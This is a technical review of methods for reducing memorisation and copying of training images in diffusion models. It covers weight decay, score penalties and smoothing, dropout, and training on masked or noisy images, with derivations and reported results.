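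Experiments on networks with batch normalisation agree with this. In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), the weights of networks without decay grew during training, and their effective learning rate fell tenfold in the first 50 epochs, while decay kept it roughly constant. This effect on the learning rate accounted for nearly all the benefit of decay, under both Adam and plain gradient descent. According to *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023), which reviews this literature, Li and Arora showed that an exponentially rising learning rate can entirely replace weight decay in gradient descent with momentum, for weights whose scale does not matter.

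This argument applies only partly to image diffusion models. Many of their layers add their output to an earlier, unscaled signal before the next normalisation layer, so shrinking the weights of one such layer changes the function. The final layer has no normalisation after it, so decay limits it directly. Strong decay can also shrink the weights so much that training becomes unstable or fails to fit the data, which may have happened at decay values of 0.05 and 0.1 in the CIFAR-10 runs.

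If decay works mainly through the learning rate, changing the learning rate directly should reduce copying just as much. *The two clocks and the innovation window* offers a little support for this: in its small diffusion transformers, changing the learning rate could delay copying, while decay did little in one of the two sweeps. Weight decay would then belong with the regularising effects of the optimiser, alongside large learning rates and early stopping, which in simple models is equivalent to a ridge penalty. A penalty on the steepness of the network's output avoids the problem, because rescaling the weights cannot reduce the penalty unless the output also becomes less steep.

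## Penalising the size of the learned score

Baptista and colleagues tested Tikhonov regularisation, which adds the squared size of the learned score to the training objective. This penalty keeps the score from growing without limit at low noise but does not change its direction.

### The penalty and its exact solution

Fix a noisy image $x$ and a noise level $\sigma$, and write $g$ for the empirical score there. Training without a penalty minimises $\lVert s-g\rVert^2$ over the network's score $s$. The penalised objective adds $\gamma\lVert s\rVert^2$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength and may depend on $\sigma$. Completing the square gives

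$$\lVert s-g\rVert^2+\gamma\lVert s\rVert^2=(1+\gamma)\,\Bigl\lVert s-\frac{g}{1+\gamma}\Bigr\rVert^2+\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\lVert g\rVert^2 .$$

The last term does not contain $s$, so the minimum is at $s = g/(1+\gamma)$. At each noise level, the penalty shrinks all the empirical score vectors by the same factor without changing their direction. Training does not require computing $g$, because the usual denoising objective with the same penalty has the same minimiser.

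A constant $\gamma$ is not enough. With $\gamma = 1$ the score is half as large, but half of something that grows without limit still grows without limit. The empirical score is $(D-x)/\sigma^2$, where $D$ is the perfect denoiser's estimate, so the factor $1+\gamma$ has to grow like $1/\sigma^2$ to keep the score finite. Baptista and colleagues therefore set $\gamma = c/\sigma^2$, with $c$ a small positive number, which gives

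$$s(x;\sigma) = \frac{D(x;\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2+c} .$$

If training weights each noise level by $\sigma^2$, as is common, the penalty reduces to $c$ times the squared size of the score and takes one extra line of code to implement.

In the example with two training points at $-1$ and $+1$, the empirical score at $x = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ is 70. With $c = 0.01$ it falls to 35. The true score for a bell curve is about $-0.3$, so the penalised score is still far too large and has the wrong sign.

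The penalty also shrinks the score when the score is right. Suppose the network would otherwise have learned the bell curve's true score exactly, and generation starts from a very high noise level. Solving the equation for the generated values gives a standard deviation of about 1.02 for $c = 0.01$ and about 1.14 for $c = 0.1$, instead of 1. More training data would not remove this error unless $c$ shrank as the dataset grew.

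### One training image

The effect on copying is easiest to calculate when there is a single training image $y$, so that the denoiser always returns $y$. With very small steps, generation follows the equation $dx/d\sigma = -\sigma s$. Putting in the penalised score gives

$$\frac{dx}{d\sigma} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma^2+c}\,(x-y) .$$

The distance from $x$ to $y$ is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}$ throughout. Between the highest noise level $\sigma_{\max}$ and zero noise, it shrinks by the factor

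$$\sqrt{\frac{c}{c+\sigma_{\max}^2}} .$$

Without a penalty, $c = 0$ and the sample ends exactly at the training image. With $\sigma_{\max} = 1$, the sample's final distance from that image is about 10 per cent of its starting distance for $c = 0.01$ and about 1 per cent for $c = 0.0001$.

The starting distance is almost entirely noise when $\sigma_{\max}$ is large. The process ends at the training image plus noise with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{c}$, much as if ordinary generation had stopped at that noise level. Baptista and colleagues similarly describe the penalty as a way of ending the process before it reaches the data.

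Such a sample can pass a distance test without being new. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, with 3,072 pixel values whose standard deviation is about 0.5, setting $c = 0.1$ leaves noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. This makes the picture very grainy but probably still recognisable. The grainy copy is about 17.5 from its source, and would be about 43 from an unrelated photograph whose pixels were independent of the source's. The ratio is 0.41, so the copy would count as a new image under the one-third rule. A denoiser could recover a cleaner version of it.

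Real training sets contain more than one image, and at high noise the denoiser averages many of them. The calculation applies once a sample has settled near one image that lies far from the others. Baptista and colleagues acknowledge more generally that preventing collapse onto the training data does not necessarily produce novel content. They cite an example by Li, Chen and Li of a score that has a small estimation error but generates only training data blurred with Gaussian noise.

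### Twenty points in two dimensions

Baptista and colleagues tested the penalty on 20 points drawn from a two-dimensional bell curve. They computed the penalised empirical score from its formula, without a network, and generated 1,000 samples for each value of $c$ from 0.00001 to 0.1. They counted a sample as a copy if it lay within 0.01 of a training point. Nearly all the samples were copies at $c = 0.00001$, but most were not at $c = 0.01$ and above.

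The single-image formula predicts almost the same result. If every sample were a training point plus noise with standard deviation $\sqrt{c}$, about 99 per cent would lie within 0.01 of a training point at $c = 0.00001$, and fewer than 1 per cent at $c = 0.01$. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish new samples from slightly displaced copies. At $c = 0.1$ the displacement is about 0.32, close to the typical gap between neighbouring points, so the samples begin to fill the space between them. Filling these gaps is unusually easy in two dimensions. In the space of photographs, the gaps between training images are vast, and a random displacement almost never produces another realistic photograph.

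They then trained a small ReLU network on 20 such points with the penalty in its loss. Because training is random, they loosened the tolerance for counting a sample as a copy to 0.1. As $c$ fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the samples moved closer to the training points and the learned score moved closer to the steep empirical one. During generation, however, a penalised sample carries more noise than its nominal noise level. A larger network would have to denoise inputs unlike those it was trained on, and the exact formulas do not predict how well it would do this.

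Most diffusion models predict the added noise, and the sampler divides this prediction by $\sigma$ to get the score, which forces the score to grow at low noise. Baptista and colleagues also trained networks to predict the score directly, and these copied less than the noise-predicting networks at every width and training time they tried. Their image experiments examined only training time and network size, so they did not test the penalty on photographs.

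### A floor under the density

Wibisono, Wu and Yang (2024), in *Optimal score estimation via empirical Bayes smoothing*, proposed a change that acts only in some places. The score is the gradient of the density divided by the density. Far from every training image the density is tiny, and dividing by it produces a large arrow from very little evidence. They put a floor $\varepsilon$ under the denominator:

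$$\hat s(x) = \frac{\nabla \hat p(x)}{\max(\hat p(x),\,\varepsilon)} ,$$

where $\hat p$ is the density of the noisy training images. Where the density exceeds the floor, the score does not change. Below the floor, the arrow shrinks in proportion to the density. The name comes from empirical Bayes, a branch of statistics that estimates a prior distribution from the data, and that supplied the theory behind the floor.

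In the two-point example, a generated value of 0.3 at $\sigma = 0.1$ lies so far from both training points that the floor reduces its score to practically zero. The value therefore stays at 0.3, which is not a training point. A value of 0.95 lies where the density is high, so it still moves to the training point at 1. The floor thus protects samples that are between training images when the noise becomes low, but does little for those already close to a training image.

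Wibisono and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true score as the number of training examples $n$ grows, assuming that the true score has a finite Lipschitz constant and that extreme values are rare. Smoothing the data with Gaussian noise of variance $h$ adds an error of order $h$, and the randomness of the sample adds one of order $1/(nh^{1+d/2})$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The two are equal when $h = n^{-2/(d+4)}$. With this $h$ and a floor of $n^{-2}$, which affects the error only slightly, the average squared error of the score falls like $n^{-2/(d+4)}$, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no method has a better rate in the worst case.

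At this rate, halving the error takes 8 times as many examples in two dimensions, 128 times as many in ten, and about $10^{463}$ times as many in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 photograph. Image models learn from far fewer examples than this, presumably because photographs have much more structure than the theorem assumes.

Baptista and colleagues tried the floor on their 20 points and found that raising it reduced the collapse onto the training data, much as the penalty did. They prefer its theoretical basis but warn about the computation it requires. At every step, the sampler has to compare the current image with every training image, which means 50,000 comparisons for CIFAR-10. Whoever runs the generator therefore needs a copy of the training set, which defeats the purpose if the images are private.

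The size of the floor would also be a problem for images. Baptista and colleagues left out the constant in front of each bell curve, so the sum they compared with the floor is about 0.37 or more for a typical noisy point in two dimensions. For a typical noisy CIFAR-10 photograph, it would be near $e^{-1536}$. A floor of 0.01 would then reduce the score to almost nothing everywhere, and samples would hardly move during generation. An image version would need a floor that depended on the dimension and the noise level.

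### Softening the weights

Shrinking the score leaves it pointing at the nearest training image. In *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wright instead divided the exponent in the weight that the denoiser gives each training image by a temperature $T$, so that the score points towards a group of similar images. If the squared distances to two training images differ by 1 at $\sigma = 0.1$, the ratio of their weights falls from about $5\times10^{21}$ to about 150 with $T = 10$, and to below 3 with $T = 50$.

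They apply this during training, but only below a threshold noise level. There, the network's target is a weighted average of the directions towards a clean image's $K$ nearest neighbours in the training set, rather than the direction towards the image itself. They also remove the noise level from the network's inputs, which they call noise unconditioning. The network then learns one score for all noise levels, in which distant training images keep more influence.

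Their smallest dataset had 1,000 photographs of pet cats and 200 of caracals, a wild cat. They generated 1,000 images with each model and used a looser rule than usual, counting an image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than two thirds as far away as the second-nearest. This rule could not separate the methods on CIFAR-10, so they generated 100,000 images per model, selected suspicious ones by pixel and feature distance, and had a person inspect each pair.

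| Training method | Cat copies per 1,000 | CIFAR-10 copies per 100,000 | CIFAR-10 copies without three repeated car images | CIFAR-10 FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 128 | 514 | 324 | 6.5 |
| Noise unconditioning | 92 | 447 | 264 | 7.3 |
| Also temperature $1/\sigma$, $K = 30$ | 11 | 426 | 172 | 8.1 to 8.3 |

The drop on the cat dataset is large, but without an FID for those models it is hard to say how much quality they lost. On CIFAR-10 the improvement is smaller and the FID gets worse. With only 10 neighbours, the model made 530 copies, slightly more than the standard model.

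Most of the remaining copies on CIFAR-10 were of three car images that recur in the training set, two of them more than 50 times. Averaging over neighbours does not help with these, because a repeated image's nearest neighbours are its own duplicates. Zhou, Zhang and Wright recommend removing duplicates before training with either their method or the standard one.

Image quality depends heavily on how the neighbours are chosen. With a temperature of $7/\sigma$ and 100 neighbours chosen by pixel distance, the FID on CIFAR-10 rose to 50.8. Choosing the neighbours by the features of an image-recognition network gave an FID of 8.0. On CelebA, too many pixel neighbours produced a blurred average face. Averaging neighbours apparently gives a useful target only if they resemble each other in content. Searching for neighbours in feature space added less than 2 per cent to the time per training batch.

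On larger datasets, ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels and CelebA-HQ at 256 by 256, they compared samples only by eye. They saw fewer fine details in the ImageNet samples from the model without noise conditioning and suggest that this may reduce copying, but they did not count copies there.

*Reducing Diffusion Model Memorization with Higher Order Langevin Dynamics* (May 2026) smooths the score through the generation process. It adds variables that behave like the image's velocity and acceleration. The score acts on the last of these variables, so its sudden changes are averaged over time before they reach the image. Adding more variables makes this effect smoother, and the paper reports less copying on real data as a result.

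### Use in practice

Score penalties and score smoothing still seem to be little used in practice, as Baptista and colleagues remarked of remedies for memorisation. In May 2026, Marion and Wu surveyed the explanations for why diffusion models do not copy their training data and listed only implicit restraints. Stable Diffusion uses latent diffusion, which works on compressed images, and Zhou, Zhang and Wright list this as future work.

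The size of the score is also used during generation as a warning sign of memorisation. *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (2026) notes that most recent methods for detecting memorised prompts measure this size, since an unusually large score indicates a sharp peak around a training image. The usual response is to alter the numerical form of the prompt or the starting noise. This does not change the trained model, so it can still produce copies if someone runs it without the check.

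## The case for dropout

Unlike score penalties, dropout is already common in diffusion models. Designers of image generators have used it on small datasets since 2020, at rates such as 0.1 or 0.3. They chose these rates because the images looked better, and there is little evidence on whether dropout reduces copying.

### What dropout does in a training step

Each layer of a network takes as input a list of numbers, the previous layer's activations. Dropout sets each activation to zero with probability $p$, the dropout rate, and multiplies the others by $1/(1-p)$ to keep the average signal the same. It makes a new random choice for every image at every training step. At a rate of 0.3, about 300 of every 1,000 activations become zero and the other 700 are multiplied by 1.43. Dropout is off during generation, so the network uses every activation.

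A network trained this way cannot depend on any single activation, because each one is often missing. If one unit alone stored the position of a scratch in one training photograph, the network would lose that detail in 30 per cent of the training steps. It should do better by relying on patterns that many units detect and many images share.

### Dropout as an L2 penalty

In linear regression this effect has an exact formula. The model predicts a target $t$ from inputs $h_1, h_2, \dots$ as the sum of $w_j h_j$. Dropout multiplies each input by a random factor, which is $1/(1-p)$ with probability $1-p$ and zero otherwise. The factor has mean 1 and variance $p/(1-p)$. The expected squared error is the error of the average prediction, squared, plus the variance of the prediction:

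$$\mathbb{E}\,(t-\text{prediction})^2 = \Bigl(t-\sum_j w_j h_j\Bigr)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2 h_j^2 .$$

With an input of 2 and a weight of 3, the prediction without dropout is 6. At a dropout rate of 0.3, the prediction is 0 in 30 per cent of the steps and 8.57 in the rest. Its average is still 6, but its variance is 15.4, which is $0.43 \times 6^2$.

The last term of the formula is an L2 penalty with strength $p/(1-p)$, which is 0.11 at a dropout rate of 0.1, 0.43 at 0.3 and 1 at 0.5. Unlike an ordinary L2 penalty, it multiplies each squared weight by the square of its input. If an earlier layer makes an input ten times larger and the weight becomes ten times smaller, the dropout penalty stays the same, while an ordinary L2 penalty on that weight falls by a factor of 100.

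U-Nets usually apply dropout just before the last convolution of each residual block, after a normalisation layer. The inputs to that convolution therefore have a roughly standard scale, so dropout acts much like an ordinary L2 penalty on its weights. Because the convolution comes last in its block, normalisation does not fully cancel the effect of shrinking these weights. Dropout therefore avoids part of the problem with weight decay.

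### Storing a single image

A small calculation shows how dropout should affect copying. Suppose that one unit has the activation $h$ when the noisy input comes from one particular training image, and is silent otherwise. Without this unit, the network's estimate of some pixel in that image is too low by $r$. The unit adds $wh$ to the estimate, so the expected squared error is

$$(r-wh)^2+\frac{p}{1-p}(wh)^2 ,$$

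which is smallest at $wh = (1-p)\,r$. The unit learns to supply 90 per cent of the missing detail at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 70 per cent at 0.3. If $k$ such units share the work equally, together they supply the fraction

$$\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{p}{(1-p)\,k}} .$$

Storing the same detail in several units can remove most of dropout's restraint on memorisation in a wide network. At a dropout rate of 0.3, ten such units supply 96 per cent of the detail.

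The number of training images $N$ does not appear in this result, because the error and the dropout penalty both arise only when the image comes up in training. An ordinary L2 penalty applies at every training step. With the penalty $\lambda w^2/2$, the single unit supplies the fraction $h^2/(h^2+N\lambda/2)$ of the missing detail. For $h=1$ and $\lambda=0.001$, this is 67 per cent with 1,000 training images and 4 per cent with 50,000. The L2 penalty therefore suppresses details found in only one image more strongly as the training set grows, which may be one reason why weight decay reduced copying more with 2,000 photographs than with 1,000 in the experiments by Gu and colleagues.

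### Why the formula is only a guide for denoisers

A denoiser is not a linear model, but part of the argument carries over because its training loss is still a squared error. Write $D_m$ for the denoiser's output when dropout removes a particular random set $m$ of activations, and $\bar D$ for the average of these outputs. For any network and any clean image $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}_m\lVert D_m-y\rVert^2=\lVert \bar D-y\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}_m\lVert D_m-\bar D\rVert^2 .$$

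The last term measures how much the output varies depending on which activations are dropped, and training reduces it. For small disturbances it is roughly $p/(1-p)$ times the sum of $h_j^2\,\lVert\partial D/\partial h_j\rVert^2$ over the activations. This is the linear formula with each weight replaced by the output's sensitivity to that activation.

Removing 30 per cent of the activations is not a small disturbance, however, and generation uses the full network, whose output may differ from $\bar D$. The penalty also discourages the output from changing sharply with any one activation, whereas copying requires it to change sharply with the noisy image. The output can still do so if many units share the change, so a dropout rate sets no definite limit on the steepness of the learned score.

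### How dropout entered diffusion models

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that diffusion models could generate high-quality images. They tried dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and chose 0.1. Without dropout, the samples were worse and reminded them of the artefacts of an overfitted PixelCNN++, an earlier model that generates images pixel by pixel. On their other datasets (CelebA-HQ and collections of bedrooms, churches and cats), they set dropout to zero without trying other values. Dataset size probably doesn't explain this choice, since CelebA-HQ has 30,000 photographs and CIFAR-10 has 50,000.

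To check for overfitting, Ho and colleagues compared how many bits the CIFAR-10 model needed to encode training and test images. The difference was at most 0.03 bits per pixel value, so they concluded that the model was not overfitting. They also displayed samples beside their nearest training images. They did not report a memorisation ratio or compare these results across dropout rates.

A year later, Nichol and Dhariwal (2021), in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, changed the noise schedule, the list of noise levels used in training. In the earlier "linear" schedule, images were almost pure noise for about a quarter of the steps. Their "cosine" schedule adds noise more slowly, so the network trains more often on images that are still partly visible. On CIFAR-10 with dropout at 0.1, the cosine model reached its best FID sooner than the linear model and then got worse.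 Nichol and Dhariwal tried dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and found that 0.1 worked best for the linear schedule and 0.3 for the cosine schedule.

They suggested that the cosine schedule leads to faster overfitting either because it adds less noise, and noise itself regularises, or because it makes the training task easier to optimise. A third possibility is that it trains more at intermediate noise levels, where *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* found that a network first begins to fit individual images.

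They were surprised to see overfitting on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels too, a dataset of more than a million photographs. A little dropout improved the best FID, but the model took longer to reach the same quality and still overfitted in the end. They advised stopping training early and using any extra computation for a larger model. On this evidence, dropout delays overfitting, and its benefit depends on how long training lasts.

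Both papers judged dropout by FID, likelihood or the look of the samples, not by copying, so the rate they preferred may not be the one that produces the fewest copies. FID probably worsened in these experiments because of visible artefacts, which Nichol and Dhariwal noticed in their overfitted CIFAR-10 models. The worsening is not a sign of copying, which tends to improve FID.

### Copying despite strong dropout

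The clearest negative result comes from *Spatial Functa* (2023), a DeepMind paper on compact representations of images. It turns each CIFAR-10 photograph into a small grid of 1,024 numbers, from which a shared network can rebuild the picture, and trains diffusion models to generate such grids. The class-conditional models, which also received a label such as "dog" or "truck", copied a subset of the training images almost perfectly at several model sizes. With strong dropout they either still copied or produced poor images, and no dropout rate tested avoided both problems. The paper contrasts this with the useful compromise that Nichol and Dhariwal had found on ordinary pixels.

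A class label makes copying easier because the perfect denoiser for "dog" averages only the 5,000 dog photographs, so the nearest one dominates at a higher noise level than it would among all 50,000. Removing the labels worked better than dropout. For each model type, the table gives the dropout rate of the model with the best FID. The grids differ in shape and in how the shared network reads values between cells.

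| Grid | Reading between cells | Dropout, no labels | FID, no labels | Dropout, with labels | FID, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 × 16 | nearest cell | 0.4 | 16.5 | 0.1 | 11.2 |
| 8 × 8 × 16 | linear | 0.4 | 25.6 | 0 | 11.6 |
| 4 × 4 × 64 | nearest cell | 0.4 | 44.6 | 0 | 10.4 |
| 4 × 4 × 64 | linear | 0.4 | 71.2 | 0 | 11.0 |

All four models trained with labels copied training data. Selecting by FID favoured little or no dropout for these models, probably because copies score well. The models trained without labels had the strongest dropout in the table, but this does not show that dropout prevented copying, because the absence of labels may have prevented it instead.

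The copying models still had an FID of about 10 because they did not copy evenly. The experimenters generated 5,000 images per class and counted the distinct training images among them. Drawing 5,000 times at random from 5,000 photographs, with repeats allowed, would give 3,161 distinct ones on average. The model produced between 1,219 and 1,927, depending on the class. Anyone who relied on FID alone could have mistaken these copies for moderately good new images.

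*Spatial Functa* does not report copying at each dropout rate, and its models generated compressed representations. Its result shows that dropout can fail, but not how much dropout reduces copying at a given rate.

### Dropout in small networks

Zeno and colleagues added dropout when training their minimum-norm denoisers, the small networks whose samples ended at the corners or on the surface of a box. With dropout, more samples ended outside the box. Dropout also raised the training error, especially at low noise, so fewer networks fitted the training data perfectly.

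The rise in error at low noise is expected. With little noise, a network can identify the source image almost exactly, so the error without dropout is close to zero and the variation that dropout adds makes up most of the loss. These networks estimate the clean image directly. In models that predict the noise instead, the error in the resulting estimate of the clean image is only $\sigma$ times the error in the prediction, which is small at low noise. The effect on a large image model could therefore be milder.

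A sample outside the box may be a training point that the network failed to denoise fully, like the grainy copies that a score penalty produces, rather than a useful new sample. Zeno and colleagues do not state the dropout rate for this experiment or claim that fewer samples ended at training points, so the experiment is weak evidence that dropout prevents copying.

### Planted duplicates

In *From Modes to Memories* (2026), López Amado, Fumero and Locatello trained a CIFAR-10 model with a dropout rate of 0.3, following the recipe of Nichol and Dhariwal. They chose 64 photographs and repeated each between 2 and 800 times in the training set, which grew from 50,000 to 62,616 examples. The model then generated 50,000 images, of which 16,605, or 33 per cent, were copies of the 64 photographs.

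The repeated photographs made up about 20 per cent of the training examples, so a model that reproduced its training set exactly would have generated them about 20 per cent of the time. This model generated them even more often. The copies raised the FID to 26.5. Without them it was 4.7, compared with 3.9 for a released model of the same design trained without planted duplicates.

López Amado and colleagues also measured how stable each image was under repeated denoising. They fed an image to the denoiser at a fixed noise level, fed the output back in, and repeated this up to 50 times. The critical scale is the highest noise level at which the image stays roughly unchanged. Its median was almost the same for training photographs that appeared once (0.142) and photographs outside the training set (0.137), but ranged from 1.04 to 1.43 for photographs that appeared at least 8 times.

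Dropout at 0.3 thus failed to stop the model from copying heavily repeated images. Whether it helped with the others is less clear. The released model did not copy ordinary photographs, but the experiment by Gu and colleagues on the full dataset suggests that 50,000 images may be enough to prevent that without dropout. In the calculation for a single stored image, dropout has the same effect however often the image recurs, so it does not explain why the network memorised repeated photographs but not the rest.

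Even for the repeated photographs, the network's critical scale was only about 15 to 20 per cent of the perfect denoiser's. Dropout, the limited training time or the architecture could have caused this gap. Separating these causes would require training the same model on the same duplicates without dropout.

None of these five papers reports one model's memorisation ratio at a series of dropout rates. Gu and colleagues did this for weight decay at seven strengths, and measured copying rates are also available for models trained on corrupted data, so on this evidence dropout is the least tested of the three methods. A fair test would start from a model that copies without dropout, such as one trained on 1,000 or 2,000 photographs, and record copying and image quality throughout training. If copying were measured only once, at a fixed step, slower learning could look like less copying.

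### Dropping labels instead of activations

Papers on image generators also use the word "dropout" for hiding the caption or class label in a share of the training steps. The network then receives a blank in place of the label, while its internal activations remain intact. The purpose is to train a single network to denoise both with and without a label. During generation, a method called classifier-free guidance combines the two estimates:

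$$D_{\text{guided}} = D_{\text{blank}} + g\,(D_{\text{label}}-D_{\text{blank}}) .$$

A guidance scale $g$ above 1 exaggerates the difference that the label makes, which usually gives images that match it more closely.

Label dropout and activation dropout are independent. The best ImageNet model in *Spatial Functa* was trained with 20 per cent of labels blanked and no activation dropout. The CIFAR-10 models with labels had the same share blanked and still copied training images. Hiding a label leaves the image unchanged, so the network can still learn to reproduce it without the label. López Amado and colleagues found signs of this in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which could restore a masked quarter of some memorised images without a caption.

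## Training only on corrupted images

A more drastic measure than hiding captions is to corrupt every training image before the network receives it. In *Ambient Diffusion*, Daras, Shah and colleagues (2023) expect their models to memorise individual images less "since they never observe clean training data". They have in mind data such as X-rays, where a hospital might want a model of what scans look like in general without a stored copy of any patient's scan. In the experiments, the models copy less, but image quality also falls. The reasoning is also incomplete, because a corrupted image can still contain most of what identifies the original.

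### Learning from masked images

Suppose a dataset consists of photographs with a random 80 per cent of the pixels deleted, along with a record of which ones are missing. Training a denoiser on the surviving pixels and leaving the missing ones out of the loss fails, because the network can then output anything at the missing pixels without penalty.

*Ambient Diffusion* solves this problem by deleting more pixels during training. In a 64 by 64 image, about 819 of the 4,096 pixels survive the original damage. The training procedure deletes another 10 per cent of these, about 82, adds noise to the remaining 737 and passes them to the network with a mask that marks the gaps. The network has to estimate the whole image, and the loss counts its errors on all 819 pixels that survived the original damage. In the input, the 82 newly deleted pixels look the same as the 3,277 that were already missing,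 so the network can keep its loss low only by estimating every missing pixel well. Daras and colleagues compare this to a test in which the teacher marks only some of the questions and the students do not know which.

Let $A$ keep the pixels that survived the original damage and $\tilde A$ those that survived both deletions. With $y$ the clean image and $x$ its noisy version, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert A\,\bigl(D(\tilde A x,\tilde A;\sigma)-y\bigr)\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

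The proof that this works is short. Let $f$ be the difference between the network's output and the expected clean image given the network's input. The loss equals a constant plus the average of $\lVert Af\rVert^2$. If the original damage removed a share $p$ of the pixels and training removes a further share $\delta$ of the rest, a pixel missing from the input counts towards the loss with probability

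$$\frac{(1-p)\,\delta}{(1-p)\,\delta+p},$$

which is 2.4 per cent for $p = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.1$. This is small but not zero, so the loss reaches its minimum only when $f$ is zero at every pixel. In theory $\delta$ can be as small as one likes. In practice, Daras and colleagues had to raise it from 0.1 to 0.3 for faces with 90 per cent of the pixels missing, because the network otherwise estimated the missing pixels badly.

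Generation is only approximate because it requires the expected clean image given a complete noisy image, and the network has learned to estimate this only from images with missing pixels. Daras and colleagues therefore pick one random mask at the start and apply it to the network's input at every step. The hidden pixels become averages of their plausible values, which blurs the picture when few pixels are visible. A slower sampler that compares several masks hardly helped, improving the FID on CIFAR-10 from 11.70 to 11.59 at 20 per cent deletion.

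The table gives the FID of EDM models that they trained from scratch on celebrity faces (CelebA-HQ), animal faces (AFHQ) and CIFAR-10.

| Pixels deleted | CelebA-HQ | AFHQ | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 4.5 | 11.7 |
| 60% | 6.1 | 10.1 | 28.9 |
| 80% | 11.2 | 16.8 | 46.3 |
| 90% | 25.5 | 41.0 | – |

Quality falls fastest on CIFAR-10, perhaps because its photographs are so small that each pixel matters more.

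To measure copying, Daras and colleagues fine-tuned DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image model that works directly on pixels, on 3,000 faces from CelebA. They generated 10,000 images from each version of the model and computed the DINOv2 similarity of each to its nearest training image. On these faces, a similarity above 0.95 roughly means the same person, and one below 0.75 usually means an unrelated face. Ordinary fine-tuning often produced near-identical copies. After fine-tuning on faces with 80 per cent of the pixels deleted, the similarities were clearly lower, and the researchers found no near-identical copies by eye. With only 300 damaged faces they again saw no copying, but the pictures were very poor.

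They also fine-tuned the model on 155 MRI scans of brains with tumours, each missing a block that covered a quarter of the scan. During training, they hid a second block of the same size in each scan. The fine-tuned model generated complete scans, so the method can also handle missing blocks, not only scattered missing pixels. They call this a toy demonstration and don't claim that the scans are diagnostically useful. They measured copying only on the faces. DeepFloyd IF had already learned from a large collection of images before fine-tuning, so neither experiment shows what a model could learn from a few damaged images alone.

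A fifth of the pixels still gives a lot of information about a face. In a restoration test on CelebA-HQ, the method filled in faces with 80 per cent of their pixels missing, with a typical error of about 5 per cent of the brightness range. The loss encourages a network to store the visible pixels of its training faces, and a network that did this and could fill gaps this well could produce something close to the original. Withholding part of each image is therefore weaker protection than it sounds, and Daras and colleagues make no strict privacy claim.

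### Learning from noisy images

The masking method cannot handle images that also contain noise. *Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie* (Daras, Dimakis and Daskalakis, 2024) solved the problem of training on noisy images for datasets whose only damage is Gaussian noise of a known strength.

Let $x_n$ be a stored training image, which is a clean image $y$ plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma_n$. Training adds more noise to reach a higher level $\sigma$:

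$$x = x_n + \sqrt{\sigma^2-\sigma_n^2}\;n .$$

Variances of independent noises add up, so $x$ is also the clean image plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If one knew $y$, the total noise in $x$ would be $x-y$, and the best guess would divide it between the old noise and the new in proportion to their variances. The old noise would get the share $\sigma_n^2/\sigma^2$, so the expected value of $x_n$ would be $y + (\sigma_n^2/\sigma^2)(x-y)$. Since $y$ is unknown, one averages over the clean images that could lie underneath $x$. This replaces $y$ with its expected value, which is what a perfect denoiser $D(x;\sigma)$ returns:

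$$\mathbb{E}[x_n \mid x] = \frac{\sigma^2-\sigma_n^2}{\sigma^2}\,D(x;\sigma)+\frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma^2}\,x .$$

A network can learn the left-hand side by ordinary least squares, because training has both $x$ and $x_n$. The ambient loss therefore builds a prediction of $x_n$ out of the network's output and compares it with the stored image:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Bigl\lVert \frac{\sigma^2-\sigma_n^2}{\sigma^2}\,D(x;\sigma)+\frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma^2}\,x-x_n\Bigr\rVert^2 .$$

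With unlimited data, the denoiser for clean images minimises the loss, even though the loss contains no clean images. Daras and colleagues derive the same formula by writing the score at $x$ relative to the clean image and relative to the stored one, then setting the two expressions equal.

Many text-to-image models shrink the clean image as they add noise, so that $\alpha^2 = 1-\sigma^2$, and the coefficients change accordingly. Suppose the data have noise level 0.6 and the training step uses 0.8. Then $\alpha$ is 0.8 for the stored image and 0.6 for the noisier one:

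$$x_n = 0.8\,y + 0.6\,n_1, \qquad x = 0.6\,y + 0.8\,n_2 .$$

To get from $x_n$ to $x$, training multiplies by 0.75 and adds new noise of variance 0.4375. The total noise in $x$ has variance 0.64, so the new noise accounts for 68.4 per cent of it on average. Subtracting this share from $x$ and undoing the multiplication gives

$$\mathbb{E}[x_n \mid x] = \frac{x-0.684\,(x-0.6\,D)}{0.75} = 0.547\,D+0.422\,x .$$

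If the network's clean estimate for some pixel is 0.5 and the noisy input is 1.0, the formula predicts 0.695 for the stored pixel. The loss is the squared difference between this prediction and the pixel's stored value.

### Below the data's own noise level

The formula works only at noise levels above that of the data, which is 0.6 in the example. Lowering the training level from 0.8 to 0.61 reduces the coefficient of $D$ from 0.547 to 0.041, so at 0.61 an error in predicting the stored image becomes an error about 25 times as large in the clean estimate. At 0.6 the coefficient is zero and $x$ is the stored image itself, so the loss is the same whatever the network outputs. Below 0.6 there is nothing to train on, since adding noise to an image cannot make it less noisy.

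Generation needs the denoiser at these low levels too. Daras and colleagues supply it with a consistency condition:

$$D(x;\sigma)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[D(x';\sigma')\bigr],\qquad \sigma'<\sigma ,$$

where $x'$ is an image that the model's own generation process, run with added randomness, reaches from $x$. The current estimate has to equal the average of the later estimates. In the example with training points at $-1$ and $+1$, the perfect denoiser's estimate of 0.29 at $\sigma=1$ moves to $+1$ in about 65 per cent of runs and to $-1$ in the rest as the noise falls, and the average remains 0.29.

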